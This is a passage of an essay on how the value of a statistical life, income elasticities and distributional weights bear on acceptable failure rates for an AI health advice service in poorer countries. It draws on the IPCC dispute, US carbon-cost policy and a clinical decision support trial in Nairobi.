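| 1 | 170,000 | 59 per 100,000 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 24,000 | 416 per 100,000 | 42 |

All three elasticities lie within the range that published studies support, but they give VSLs that differ fifty-fold. The best failure rate is inversely proportional to the VSL, so it also differs fifty-fold. Under Tsoy's cost curve, where each further cut in failures is more expensive than the last, it would still differ about sevenfold. A company that wants a loose threshold in a poor country can therefore choose a high elasticity and cite published studies to support it.

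The range nearly disappears if the company makes one system for both countries, because the rich country's users then account for most of the sum. Moving the elasticity from 0.5 to 1.5 changes the best shared failure rate by only about 12 percent. The elasticity matters mainly for safety measures that someone has to pay for separately in each place, such as human review or testing in a local language.

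Starting from a base with a closer income also makes the result less sensitive to the elasticity. Half a point of elasticity multiplies or divides the result by the square root of the income ratio, which is about 7 for a ratio of 50 but only 2 for a ratio of 4. This is one reason to follow the OECD in using the smallest group that a country belongs to. For Tanzania, the OECD starts from the value for low- and middle-income countries and gets about 240,000 dollars at an elasticity of 1 and 127,000 at 1.5, less than a twofold difference. But the value jumps where two groups meet. A country with an income of 13,485 dollars per person would have a VSL of 1.7 million if it counted as high-income and 1.1 million if it didn't. The OECD suggests averaging the two values.

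Robinson and colleagues wrote guidance for poorer countries because earlier recommendations had mainly dealt with rich ones. They want analysts to show results for several values of a statistical life (VSL) instead of one. As Redfern and colleagues apply the guidance, the preferred option starts from an American VSL of 9.4 million dollars and uses an income elasticity of 1.5. The alternatives set the VSL at 100 or 160 times income per person. The higher multiple is about the American ratio, so using it amounts to assuming an elasticity of 1.

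An elasticity of 1.5 can produce implausibly low values for very poor countries. Pega and colleagues therefore set a minimum VSL of 20 times income per person, since people should value their lives at more than their future earnings. If the rich country in the table had an income of 80,000 dollars per person, the poor one would have 1,600, and this minimum would raise its VSL from 24,000 to 32,000 dollars.

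Pega and colleagues estimated the value of a statistical life (VSL) for World Health Organization (WHO) member states, as a stopgap until WHO updates its own methods. They started from a US government figure of 13.4 million dollars, well above the OECD's figure for the United States, and applied an income elasticity of 1 to 182 countries. The average VSL was 10.3 million dollars in high-income countries, 3.8 million in upper-middle-income ones, 1.6 million in lower-middle-income ones and 360,000 in low-income ones, adjusted for purchasing power. With an elasticity of 1.5, the low-income average drops to about 60,000. Pega and colleagues concede that choosing an elasticity for low-income countries requires a lot of expert judgement, and note that analysts who start from a different base may need a different elasticity.

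These values go out of date as countries grow richer. Pega and colleagues project that the average for low-income countries will roughly double by 2050, to $740,000. The best failure rate for a separate system would halve over the same period, so a regulator who allows a looser standard because people are poor should set a date for it to expire.

### Asking people in Ghana and Kenya

The best way to test an extrapolated value is to ask the people it applies to. Redfern and colleagues did this with GiveWell, a non-profit that recommends charities and wanted to know how the people those charities serve weigh saving a life against having more money. Between May and September 2019 they surveyed 1,820 adults from poor households in two counties of Kenya and two districts of Ghana. The average respondent lived on 329 dollars a year, or 751 dollars after adjusting for lower local prices. Fewer than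 half could read and write.

The interviewers first explained chance, using pictures and familiar examples such as lotteries and dangerous roads. They then described a new disease that would kill 20 in 1,000 people over the next ten years, and a medicine (or, for some Kenyans, a vaccine) that would lower this risk by 5 or 10 in 1,000. They asked each person the most they would pay for it. Few respondents had savings, so they could pay in small monthly or yearly instalments over ten years.

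About 63 percent of respondents passed all the comprehension checks, and the main results exclude everyone else. Those who passed would pay an average of 393 dollars for the smaller cut in risk, again adjusted for local prices, which gives a VSL of about 78,600 dollars. Spread over ten years, that is 39 dollars a year, or roughly 5 percent of what they lived on each year.

Redfern and colleagues estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) at 66,795 to 90,453 dollars. The two ends of the range come from a test of whether people respond to the size of a risk reduction. The researchers randomly chose whether each person heard first about a cut of 10 in 1,000 or 5 in 1,000. Those who heard about the larger cut first would pay 668 dollars for it, and those who heard about the smaller cut first would pay 452. Doubling the reduction raised the payment by only 48 percent, so the VSL is lower for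 the larger cut.

Many respondents also couldn't tell a risk of 10 in 1,000 from one of 10 in 10,000. Redfern and colleagues consider this a weakness of the value of a statistical life (VSL) in general, since highly literate people make the same mistake. It would be a serious obstacle to asking people about an AI health service, where the chance of death in one consultation might be 1 in 85,000. That is several hundred times smaller than the risk reductions in this survey, and nobody knows how well the answers apply to risks that small.

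Benefit transfer from the American figure with an elasticity of 1.5 predicts a VSL of only about 14,000 dollars for people this poor. The survey's central figure is more than five times higher, and Redfern and colleagues conclude that extrapolation from rich countries may underestimate how much poor people value safety. I think the evidence counts against the elasticity of 1.5 more than against extrapolation itself. An elasticity of about 1.1, close to the OECD's, would predict the survey's central estimate from the American figure. Multiplying income by 160 predicts 121,000 dollars, which is too high, but multiplying it by 100 predicts 76,000, almost exactly what the respondents said.

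For the health service, raising the value from 14,000 to 78,600 dollars would lower the best failure rate from about 7 per 1,000 to 1.3 per 1,000, and expected deaths from 71 a year to 13. Other surveys in poor populations support the higher figures. People in Burkina Faso and Tanzania valued a year of life at 3.5 to 6 times income per person, and those in the survey in Ghana and Kenya valued it at 3.9 to 5.3 times yearly spending. Many analysts still use a WHO rule of thumb of one to three times income, though WHO has tried to distance itself from it.

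The survey also shows that the people who might use the service can have incomes far from the national average. The Kenyan respondents lived on 311 dollars a year, against a national average of 1,970. At an income elasticity of 1, a VSL based on Kenya's average income would be about six times the respondents' own. A single failure-rate threshold for Kenya would therefore give the poorest users more safety than they would pay for themselves, and the richest users less.

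#### Choosing as a policymaker

Redfern and colleagues then asked the same people to imagine making decisions for their community. In one set of choices, they decided between a programme that saved more young children and one that gave cash to more poor households. These choices avoid tiny probabilities and don't depend on how much money the respondent has. On average, respondents valued saving one child under five as much as giving 1,000 dollars each to about 91 households, though the margin of error was very wide.

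The question was easier to understand, and 88 percent passed the comprehension checks. But 38 percent of respondents, and more than half of those in Ghana, always chose to save more children, no matter how many households would receive money. This makes the average unreliable, because the amount of money that would have changed their minds is unknown. Some said they doubted the cash would be handed out fairly or spent well, so not all of these refusals were about the value of a life.

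Respondents also chose between saving people of different ages. Combining the two sets of choices gives a value of about 229,000 dollars for a child under five and 25,000 for an adult under 40, adjusted for purchasing power. When the same respondents considered their own money, the figures were 93,000 for their child and 84,000 for themselves. The choices implied a negative value for people over 40. Redfern and colleagues advise against taking this literally, since nobody in the interviews argued that older people's lives had negative value, and respondents preferred to save the young almost every time.

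Whether a poor community wants a stricter threshold than its members' own spending implies depends on who is at risk. If the health service mostly answered parents' questions about small children, the policymaker's value would justify a failure rate about 60 percent lower than the parents' willingness to pay would. If it mostly served young adults, the policymaker's value would justify a rate more than three times higher than their own willingness to pay would. Redfern and colleagues think the strong preference for saving children is real and that ordinary VSL surveys miss it, which would be a reason to consult people as citizens as well as customers.

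### Exchange rates and purchasing power

A dollar buys more in Kenya than in America, so economists usually convert foreign incomes at rates that equalise what the money can buy. The OECD recommends this for benefit transfer because official exchange rates also reflect political and economic risks. The survey's value of a statistical life (VSL) is 78,600 dollars when converted this way, but about 34,000 dollars at market exchange rates.

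The right figure depends on what the company has to buy. If the precaution is a local nurse who calls patients back, her wages and the patients' willingness to pay are both in shillings, so the analyst doesn't need to convert anything. If the company has to buy engineers' time and computing power on the world market, the analyst should use 34,000. The best failure rate in the health example then rises from 1.3 to 2.9 per 1,000. Poor countries should therefore get more of their safety from local staff, and less from imported engineering, than a purchasing-power figure would imply.

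When a value of a statistical life (VSL) is transferred from one country to another, the result can depend on whether incomes are compared at market exchange rates or adjusted for prices. The average American had 77 times the income of the average respondent in Ghana and Kenya after adjusting for prices, but 176 times at market rates. If the income elasticity of the VSL is exactly 1, both methods give the same VSL once the results are converted into the same currency. If the elasticity is 1.5, using market rates gives a VSL about a third lower.

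### Results that never get published

Every figure so far depends on published studies, and researchers may not publish everything they find. If an economist's data show that workers accept *less* pay for more dangerous jobs, the implied VSL is negative. This is probably a statistical fluke, and the economist may well leave it out. A fluke in the other direction looks like an ordinary high VSL and gets published, so the published average ends up too high.

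Doucouliagos and colleagues, cited by the OECD, found that correcting for selective publication lowered the average value of a statistical life (VSL) from wage studies by 70 to 80 percent. Masterman and Viscusi later found a reduction of about 90 percent for surveys. If 80 percent were right, the American VSL would be $1.7 million instead of $8.5 million, and the best failure rate in the rich country would be about 6 per 100,000 instead of 1.2.

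The OECD did not correct for selective reporting. It argues that tests for it depend on assumptions about how the true values are distributed, and that surveys often rule out negative answers by design, which can look like selective reporting. It also knew of no official guidance that recommends a correction. Instead, it included working papers, theses and negative estimates in its data.

Viscusi and Masterman's base value of 9.6 million dollars is some evidence that selective publication is a smaller problem where the data are good. They took the figure from reviews that had already corrected for it, and they relied on studies using a detailed American census of deaths at work.

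If the bias raises the VSL by the same proportion in every country, the ratio between rich and poor countries stays the same, but if it is stronger in rich countries, the estimated elasticity is too high. For example, if the correct American VSL were 80 percent lower than the published one, and the survey in Ghana and Kenya were accurate, the elasticity would be about 0.7 instead of 1.1. Poor people would then be giving up a larger share of their income for safety than rich people do. Wang and colleagues found no sign of selective publication in the Chinese surveys, which is consistent with the bias being stronger in rich countries, but China is much richer than most of Africa. Low-income countries have too few studies for the same test.

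## The dispute over valuing lives by national income

In a 1995 report for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, a group of economists priced deaths from global warming by scaling the value of a statistical life (VSL) to national income. Several governments refused to approve the result. The argument has continued, mostly over climate policy, but it also helps to settle when a low local VSL justifies a higher failure rate for an AI system.

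### The 1995 climate report

The economists wanted to compare the cost of cutting emissions with the cost of letting the climate warm, so they needed a price for the deaths that warming would cause. They valued each death at between 1.5 million dollars in the richest countries and 100,000 in poorer ones, according to the journalist Fred Pearce (1995) in the *New Scientist* article *Global row over value of human life*. He shares a surname with David Pearce, the University College London economist at the centre of the dispute.

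India objected first, in a March 1995 letter from its environment minister, Kamal Nath, to the ministers who were about to meet at a climate conference in Berlin. The Global Commons Institute, the London pressure group that campaigned hardest against the figures, reprinted the letter in its *GCI submission to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Working Group Three* (1995). Nath called the economists' procedures "absurd and discriminatory" and rejected the idea that the monetary value of a life should depend on the victim's income. He also complained that poor countries had done little to cause the warming, and that the economists had converted their losses into dollars at market exchange rates, which made the losses look even smaller.

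At a meeting in Geneva that July, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed the chapter's summary. They wanted one value for every life, preferably the higher value. David Pearce refused to revise anything and told *New Scientist*, "This is a matter of scientific correctness versus political correctness." He said a common value might be legitimate, but the IPCC hadn't asked his team for one, and averaging the values wouldn't change the overall conclusions much. He saw no scientific basis for using the higher value for everyone.

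The way lives were valued mattered because the estimated cost of warming was close to the cost of preventing it. Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute pointed out that the economists put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 2 percent of world output, and the cost of preventing it at more than 2 percent. Governments could have concluded that it was cheaper to let the warming happen. David Pearce denied that his work was an argument for doing nothing. Meyer had also noticed an inconsistency. The economists valuing future deaths assumed that poor countries would stay poor, while other IPCC researchers forecasting emissions assumed that the same countries would grow richer.

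IPCC rules required the summary to reflect the chapter, which led to a deadlock. After several months the governments got an amended summary, but the chapter did not change. Broome (2024), in *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, thinks the critics misread the economists because the economists used the word "value" carelessly. The economists meant the money that people would pay, but their readers took them to mean how much good it does to save someone. The economists had even explained how to convert the first into the second, by giving a poor person's dollar more weight than a rich person's, but they described this as a political and ethical choice and didn't insist on it.

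After that the IPCC mostly avoided the subject. Its 2001 report recommended using the same value for a life in every country. The relevant passage, *The Use of Average Damages*, cites an estimate of about one million euros and calls such an average "equity adjusted", since it isn't what people in any particular country would pay. The 2007 report only referred back to this advice. In 2014 the IPCC suggested giving a year of healthy life the same value everywhere, and recommended weights for monetary costs and benefits in general. Broome found nothing on the value of life in the 2022 report.

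By then governments were planning around a temperature target and a carbon budget, neither of which requires putting a price on a death. Broome attributes some of the economists' loss of influence to lasting distrust over valuing lives. He regrets that loss because he thinks planning without regard to cost wastes so much that it may delay the end of emissions.

### The Kaldor-Hicks test and its critics

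The theoretical case for adding up what people would pay, without adjusting for income, comes from a test that the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. Under this test, a change is an improvement if those who gain from it could compensate those who lose and still come out ahead, even if they never pay the compensation. Many economists at the time doubted that anyone could compare two people's wellbeing, and the test let them judge policies using only sums of money.

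Broome gives a counterexample. A rich man, Dives, dislikes seeing the hovel of a poor man, Lazarus, from his castle. Dives would pay a good deal to have it moved to a worse neighbourhood, and Lazarus would agree to the move for that amount. If somebody moves the hovel without Dives paying anything, the change still passes the test, even though Dives gains a slightly better view and Lazarus loses a decent place to live.

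The Kaldor-Hicks test can also contradict itself. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a move from one state of the economy to another and the move back can both pass. He proposed also requiring that the move back fail, but in 1955 Terence Gorman found cases where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A even under this stricter rule. In practice, analysts don't apply the test. They add up what gainers would pay and what losers would accept at today's prices, which might change if the gainers actually paid. Bressler and Heal (2022), in *Valuing Excess Deaths Caused by Climate Change*, add that the test needn't hold once analysts adjust incomes for purchasing power, because nobody can transfer purchasing-power dollars.

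### How weights make the values equal

A *distributional weight* is a factor that counts a dollar for more when it goes to, or comes from, a poorer person. Since VSL = u(c)/u'(c), weighting a person's VSL by u'(c), the worth of one more dollar to them, gives:

VSL × u'(c) = u(c)

The dollars have gone, and what remains is how good it is for that person to be alive. In practice analysts set the weight by comparing incomes:

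weight = (reference income / local income)^η

Here η (eta) is the relative risk aversion from the derivation of the VSL. If η is 1, a country with a fifteenth of the reference income gets a weight of 15, so its VSL of 100,000 dollars counts as 1.5 million, the same as in the rich country. The 1995 economists had themselves noted that all lives count equally if the VSL is proportional to income and the weights are inversely proportional to it.

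The two elasticities have to match for this to work. Suppose an analyst uses an income elasticity of 1 for the VSL and an η of 1.4 for the weights. A death in a country with a twentieth of a rich country's income then counts 3.3 times as much as a death in the rich country. By the formula above, this implies that poorer people get more out of being alive than richer people do, which is hard to believe. An analyst who takes the two numbers from separate literatures can easily get this result.

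Broome warns that a uniform VSL, which looks like a simpler way to get equality, wastes money if analysts leave every other value unchanged. For example, a donor might have 800,000 dollars to spend on one of two projects in a country where people's own VSL is 100,000 dollars. A road barrier would prevent one death, and an irrigation scheme would bring benefits that the villagers would pay 700,000 dollars for. With a uniform VSL of one million dollars, the barrier passes a cost-benefit test and the irrigation scheme fails, although the villagers would pay seven times as much for the scheme. If analysts instead multiply all the villagers' benefits by ten, both projects pass and the irrigation scheme ranks first. So a poor country that has to pay for a uniform safety standard itself may buy safety with money that its people would rather spend on something else.

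#### Counting in healthy years

Broome doesn't think every life should count the same either. Saving a child usually adds more years than saving an old person, and a year in good health is better than one in bad health. So he counts *healthy life years*, and treats each one as equally good for everyone. To use this unit, an analyst takes the VSL in a country with good data, divides it by the number of healthy years people there can expect (counting later years for less, as people themselves do), and scales the result to other countries by income. The analyst then works out the exchange rates at which a healthy year costs the same everywhere, and uses those rates to convert all costs and benefits, including money, crops and doctors' time.

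Broome thinks 1.4 would be a reasonable elasticity for this. A dollar in a country with a tenth of a rich country's income would then count about 25 times as much as a dollar in the rich one. Counting years of life instead of lives matters less between countries than within one, since Switzerland has about twenty times the income of Bangladesh but a life expectancy only 15 percent longer. Within a country, counting years means that a health advice service that missed an illness in a toddler would do more harm than one that missed it in a pensioner. This agrees with the strong preference for saving children in the survey in Ghana and Kenya.

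Marc Fleurbaey and James Hammitt object that giving a year of life the same value for everyone is unfair to people with a low life expectancy. Such people tend to value extra years highly compared with other goods, so a uniform value makes the other things they buy count for less. Broome agrees that short lives are unfair, but replies that the remedy is to redistribute money to poorer countries on top of whatever the valuation recommends. He admits that treating everyone's healthy years as equally valuable is only an approximation. Life generally goes better for richer people, so their years may be somewhat better too, but reported happiness rises far less than in proportion to income.

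### What people would trade for themselves

David Pearce defended his chapter by saying it reported "actual studies" of what people in different countries would pay. Viscusi and Schoonover, in *Equitable Assignment of Standing for Intergenerational and International Environmental Policies*, make a fuller case for different values. They want regulators to count harm to people everywhere and to value it by the preferences of the people affected, which means a separate VSL for each country. They argue that applying a richer country's value replaces poor people's priorities with someone else's. They also want richer countries to subsidise poorer ones that, by these figures, gain little from climate policy.

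This argument is right about people spending their own money. Someone who would pay at most one dollar to remove a small risk is worse off if a regulator makes them pay five. Bressler and Heal accept the argument if either the people who get the safety also pay for it or someone compensates the people who lose. Neither condition holds for climate change. Americans who burn fuel get the energy, some of the resulting deaths happen in Niger decades later, and no world tax authority moves money from Americans to people in Niger.

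### American policy since 2023

Governments use the *social cost of carbon*, the dollar value of the harm done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide, to decide how strict their climate rules should be. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a new estimate in which deaths made up more than half of the harm. The EPA valued each death in proportion to the income of the country where it would happen, so one Swiss death counted as much as about twenty Bangladeshi ones. Within the United States the EPA gives every death the same value, although rich Americans would pay more for safety than poor ones.

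The EPA stressed that its figures showed only what the average resident of each country would pay and were not its own view of what a life is worth. Broome rejects this because the agency added the figures up and offered the total for choosing policies, so in practice it treated saving a Swiss person as twenty times as good. He doesn't think the word "statistical" helps either. Removing a threat that will kill one random person out of a thousand similar people does as much good as removing a threat that will kill one of them whose name is already known, so anyone who puts a price on the risk also puts a price on the death.

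In November 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, the government's guide to cost-benefit analysis, to let agencies use distributional weights. The revision suggested 1.4 for η. Most of the experts whom the office had asked to review the draft thought its approach to distribution ill-advised, according to one of them in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024 until the office withdrew it in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version. President Trump had ordered the change a few weeks earlier in *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025).

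Another of Trump's orders criticised the social cost of carbon as politicised and poorly grounded in science. In May 2025 Clark (2025), who ran the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* to consider emissions only where a statute plainly requires it, and to count only effects inside the United States unless the law demands more. Even where a court makes them estimate the tonnes emitted, they should not put a dollar value on the harm, because Clark considered the uncertainties too great. The EPA's figures had counted a Bangladeshi death as a twentieth of a Swiss one, and under this policy agencies mostly don't count Bangladeshi deaths at all.

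Other governments have gone further towards using weights. Bressler and Heal reported in 2022 that Germany used them to calculate its social cost of carbon, and that the British Treasury endorsed them for policies with large effects on who gains and who loses.

#### How much the choice matters

Bressler (2025), in *Breaking Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon*, calculated the social cost of carbon four times with the same climate model and the same deaths, changing only how much people in poorer and richer countries counted.

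| How the calculation treats income | Dollars per tonne |
|---|---|
| Each life valued in proportion to national income (the EPA's method) | 237 |
| Every life at the world average, other losses unweighted | 380 |
| All losses weighted by income | 3,567 |
| All losses weighted by income, with extra weight on the worse off | 11,839 |

The highest figure is 50 times the lowest because 83 percent of the deaths fall in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, and only 2 percent in Europe. Economists have traditionally argued most about the discount rate, which sets how much less a harm counts if it happens later, but the choice between the two best-known positions on it changed the result only fourfold. Bressler concludes that how to value lives in poorer versus richer countries is now the most consequential choice in the calculation.

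An article in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation* puts most of the blame on the discount rate instead. The official American value for a tonne of carbon dioxide went from 42 dollars under Obama to 7 or less in Trump's first term and 190 under Biden, and the discount rate accounts for much of the swing. Both explanations can be right, since officials kept changing the discount rate and mostly left the treatment of income alone. For an AI health service, discounting hardly matters because deaths from a missed illness usually occur within months or a few years, so the estimated harm depends almost entirely on how income is treated.

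Bressler's third figure means that a tonne of carbon dioxide does as much harm as taking 3,567 dollars from the reference person, an average American. That is the right comparison if average Americans pay for cutting the emissions. If Indian farmers had to pay, the same harm would equal a much smaller sum, because losing each dollar would hurt them more. So even with weighting, the price of a death depends on whose money would prevent it.

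#### International guidance in 2026

International bodies still scale the value of a life by national income. The OECD's default elasticity of 1 makes that value exactly proportional to income, and the interim WHO values from Pega and colleagues are exactly proportional too. But Pega and colleagues insist that analysts also show how the costs and benefits fall on richer and poorer people.

ECO-CHICA, a 2026 project that sought consensus, didn't settle the question. Its researchers put three rounds of questions to a panel of economists, climate scientists and others, and 46 of the 84 people invited completed every qualifying round. The panel agreed on 11 statements. Briggs, Cairns and colleagues (2026), in *The economic valuation of the health impacts of climate action (or inaction)*, report strong agreement that analysts should count deaths and illnesses in their natural units and always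 examine who gains and who loses. The panel divided over whether to use the VSL at all, and how to compare health between countries remains unresolved.

The ECO-CHICA guidance gives one useful rule: match the value to the budget that the decision affects. The Office of Health Economics (OHE), a research organisation that took part, explains in *What is a life worth in climate policy?* that an effect on a health budget should carry the value which that budget already uses, and that analysts should state their choice openly. Analysts often hadn't done so, and the values of a statistical life in the studies reviewed ranged from about 0.6 million dollars to more than 13 million.

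### Who keeps the saving

The low value of a statistical life (VSL) of the people exposed to failures is a good argument for a looser failure rate only if they get the money the looser rate saves. If somebody else gets it, the low VSL shows only how little those people would have asked to be paid for taking the risk.

Suppose the health advice service ran a separate system for the poor country, where the VSL is 85,000 dollars. Moving from the rich country's failure rate (1.2 per 100,000 consultations) to the looser one (1.2 per 1,000) would save 4.6 million dollars a year in safety work and add about 11.6 deaths. Over a million consultations, the saving is 4.60 dollars each, while patients would want about one dollar each to accept the extra risk.

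#### A developer abroad

Suppose a foreign company runs the service, adopts the looser rate and keeps its price the same. The company gains 4.6 million dollars. The patients lose protection they value at one million dollars in total and get nothing in return. The change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test because the company could have paid each patient a dollar and kept 3.6 million.

It fails if a patient's dollar is weighted more than about 4.7 times as heavily as a shareholder's. Income in the poor country is a tenth of that in the rich one, so even an η of 1 gives a weight of 10, and an η of 1.4 gives about 25. The shareholders are probably richer than their country's average, which would raise the weight further.

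The earlier formula for the best failure rate, a/(N·q·V), can take the weights in directly:

p* = (payers' weight / patients' weight) × a/(N·q·V)

The best failure rate for the same patients depends on who pays for the safety work. If the patients pay, the two weights are equal and cancel, and the best rate is 1.2 per 1,000, the same as without weights. If shareholders with the rich country's average income pay, the ratio of their weight to the patients' is 1/25 at an η of 1.4, and the best rate drops to about 5 per 100,000. Raising η to 2, to match the elasticity used to derive the poor country's VSL of 85,000, lowers the ratio to 1/100, and the company should then meet the rich country's threshold of 1.2 per 100,000.

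The company could make the looser rate acceptable by sharing the saving. A price cut of one dollar, a little over a fifth of the saving, would leave the patients no worse off by their own judgment, and a bigger cut would leave them better off. Competing developers might have to offer that much, but a single dominant supplier has little reason to. If the service is free, the company would have to compensate patients in some other way, such as by funding clinics.

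The same arithmetic is also an argument against some strict rules. If a regulator imposes the rich country's failure rate and the company adds the full 4.60 dollars to its price, patients pay 4.60 dollars for protection they value at one dollar, and they would be right to complain. The rule helps them only if the company absorbs nearly four fifths of the cost. A regulator therefore needs some idea of how the price will change to tell whether a strict rule helps poor patients.

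#### A local public service

Now suppose the poor country's health ministry builds and runs the service itself from a fixed budget, and spends any savings on other care. If vaccinating children saves a life for 5,000 dollars, as assumed earlier, the 4.6 million dollars saved by using the looser system prevents about 920 deaths, compared with the 11.6 extra deaths that system causes. The looser system saves more lives overall as long as the ministry can save a life for less than about 395,000 dollars.

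This calculation depends on the care that the safety work would displace, not on the local VSL. OHE's *Two numbers, one decision* (2026) describes choices within a fixed budget the same way. Values based on willingness to pay are typically about ten times higher than those that health systems with fixed budgets effectively use, so a ministry that used the VSL to set its acceptable failure rate might well spend too much on making its AI system safer and too little on vaccines. OHE leaves open whether the gap means that health budgets are too small or that surveys overstate what people would pay.

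The ministry's case is strong only if the money is spent as the calculation assumes. If the finance ministry takes the saving back and spends it on a stadium, patients lose safety without the health gains that were meant to justify the loss. The calculation can also justify very high risks. At 5,000 dollars a life, the best failure rate is 2 in 100, and a patient with a chronic illness who used the service ten times a year would run a 1 in 500 yearly risk of dying from its mistakes. That is twenty times the limit that Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets for members of the public. The vaccinated children are also not the patients whose illnesses the system misses, so the trade benefits the population as a whole but not everyone in it.

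Many ministries will buy the service from a foreign developer instead of building it, and the result will then depend on the contract. A discount of about 58,000 dollars would pay for enough vaccinations to save as many lives as the looser system loses, and the developer would still keep nearly 99 percent of the 4.6 million dollars it saves. A ministry that asked only whether the deal saved lives on balance would have to accept that offer, so ministries should find out how much the developer saves before agreeing to a price.

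## Unmet need and the comparison with what people have now

A health ministry can compare an AI system with the care patients have now and release it if patients would come to serious harm less often. This comparison doesn't require the ministry to put a price on anyone's life. The decision is harder when the ministry could also wait for next year's version, which will probably make fewer mistakes.

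### How long to wait for a better version

Let m be the rate of serious error without the system, including illnesses that go undiagnosed because there is nobody to ask. Let p1 be the system's error rate today, p2 its error rate after a delay of T years, and L the number of years people will need the service. Suppose releasing today's version rules out the better one, for instance because the ministry can only afford to buy once.

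If the ministry releases now, patients live with p1 for all L years, which adds up to L × p1. If it waits, they live with m for T years and with p2 for the rest, which adds up to T × m + (L − T) × p2. Waiting is right only when that sum is smaller, which simplifies to:

T(m − p2) < L(p1 − p2)

The left side is the extra errors people suffer while they wait for the better version, and the right side is the extra errors they suffer by keeping the worse version permanently.

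Suppose today's version makes a serious error in 4% of cases, the better one would do so in 2%, and people will need the service for five years. If existing care goes wrong in 10% of cases, waiting T years for the better version leads to fewer errors than using today's version for all five years only if (10 − 2) × T is less than (4 − 2) × 5. The ministry should therefore wait at most 1.25 years.

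| Error rate without the system | Longest wait worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 months |
| 10% | 15 months |
| 5% | 3 years 4 months |
| 3% | Don't release today's version |

Where existing care goes wrong in only 3% of cases, today's version is worse than what people already have, so the ministry shouldn't release it yet. Where existing care goes wrong in 1% of cases, the ministry shouldn't release the better version either.

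The health advice service misses 10% of serious illnesses. Doctors in the rich country miss 2.5%, and in the poor country half of serious illnesses go undiagnosed. If the company promised a version that missed 5%, the poor country should wait at most just under seven months for it, and the rich country should use neither version.

These answers depend heavily on whether the company keeps its promises. If the existing error rate is 10%, waiting one year results in 10% fewer errors over five years than releasing now. If the better version arrives a year late, the total is 30% higher than if the ministry had released the first version. If the better version makes errors in 3% of cases instead of 2%, the longest wait worth accepting drops from 15 months to under nine.

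A ministry can usually replace software, though. If it can release now and upgrade later, the years after the upgrade are the same whatever it does now, and only the years before matter. In those years patients face p1 instead of m, so the ministry should release as soon as p1 is below m, however close the better version is. The place with a 10% error rate goes ahead at once, and the place with 3% still waits. A looser limit on these grounds should therefore last only until the better version is available. (Medicines regulators face a similar choice with vaccines and drugs that they approve for some countries only.)

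### A trial in Nairobi's clinics

To use this method, a ministry has to measure m and p1 in the same place and the same way. Researchers have come closest to doing so at Penda Health, a company that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe but are not doctors. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red alert interrupts the officer, who has to acknowledge it but can ignore the advice.

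Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) randomly gave an AI decision support tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted a treatment as failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

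These raw rates make the tool look slightly harmful, but the two groups of patients were spread differently across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients seen with the tool and 9% of those seen without it. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the tool could have cut the odds nearly in half or raised them slightly. In absolute terms, the estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

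The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The trial was also too small to rule out rare serious harm. Six people died and 27 went to hospital during the study, and reviewers linked none of these events to the tool.

The clearest improvement was in the officers' records. A panel of Kenyan family physicians rated the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans in 2,000 visits, and officers with the tool did better on all three. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 42 (4.2%) unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, including 11 that were plainly both. Officers ignored 232 of the alerts. The panel thought the officers' decision to follow or ignore the advice was justified in only 284 cases, so poor use of the advice was much more common than bad advice.

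If the central estimate is right, m in these clinics is about 2% and p1 about 1.5%. Suppose a later version could reach 1%. If Penda could buy only once and would use the tool for five years, it should wait up to two and a half years for that version. So unmet need is little reason to hurry in clinics that are already doing well. But Penda doesn't face this choice, because it built AI Consult so that the model can be replaced, and the researchers expect newer models to be better.

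Kenya's medical device regulator decided the tool was outside its remit. Ethics committees approved the trial and an independent board monitored its safety, but no device regulator set a safety threshold.

### Why fewer errors didn't make patients better

A year earlier, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) had reported more impressive results from the same network. The team, which included staff from Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool, and independent doctors checked the records for mistakes. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other officers' patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

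The two studies are compatible. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18, which implies that officers without it made such an error in roughly a third of visits. Yet fewer than one patient in twenty failed to improve, so most of the errors evidently made no difference that patients noticed, as you would expect in clinics that mainly see coughs, fevers and stomach upsets. Alastair Denniston, who worked on the trial, explained in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many common conditions clear up by themselves, so even much better reasoning by clinicians may barely change outcomes.

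Suppose one diagnostic error in 50 leads to a bad outcome for the patient (an invented figure). Preventing an error in one visit in 18 would then spare one patient in 900 a bad outcome. A trial with fewer than 10,000 patients has almost no chance of detecting that effect. The trial's researchers estimated they would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths.

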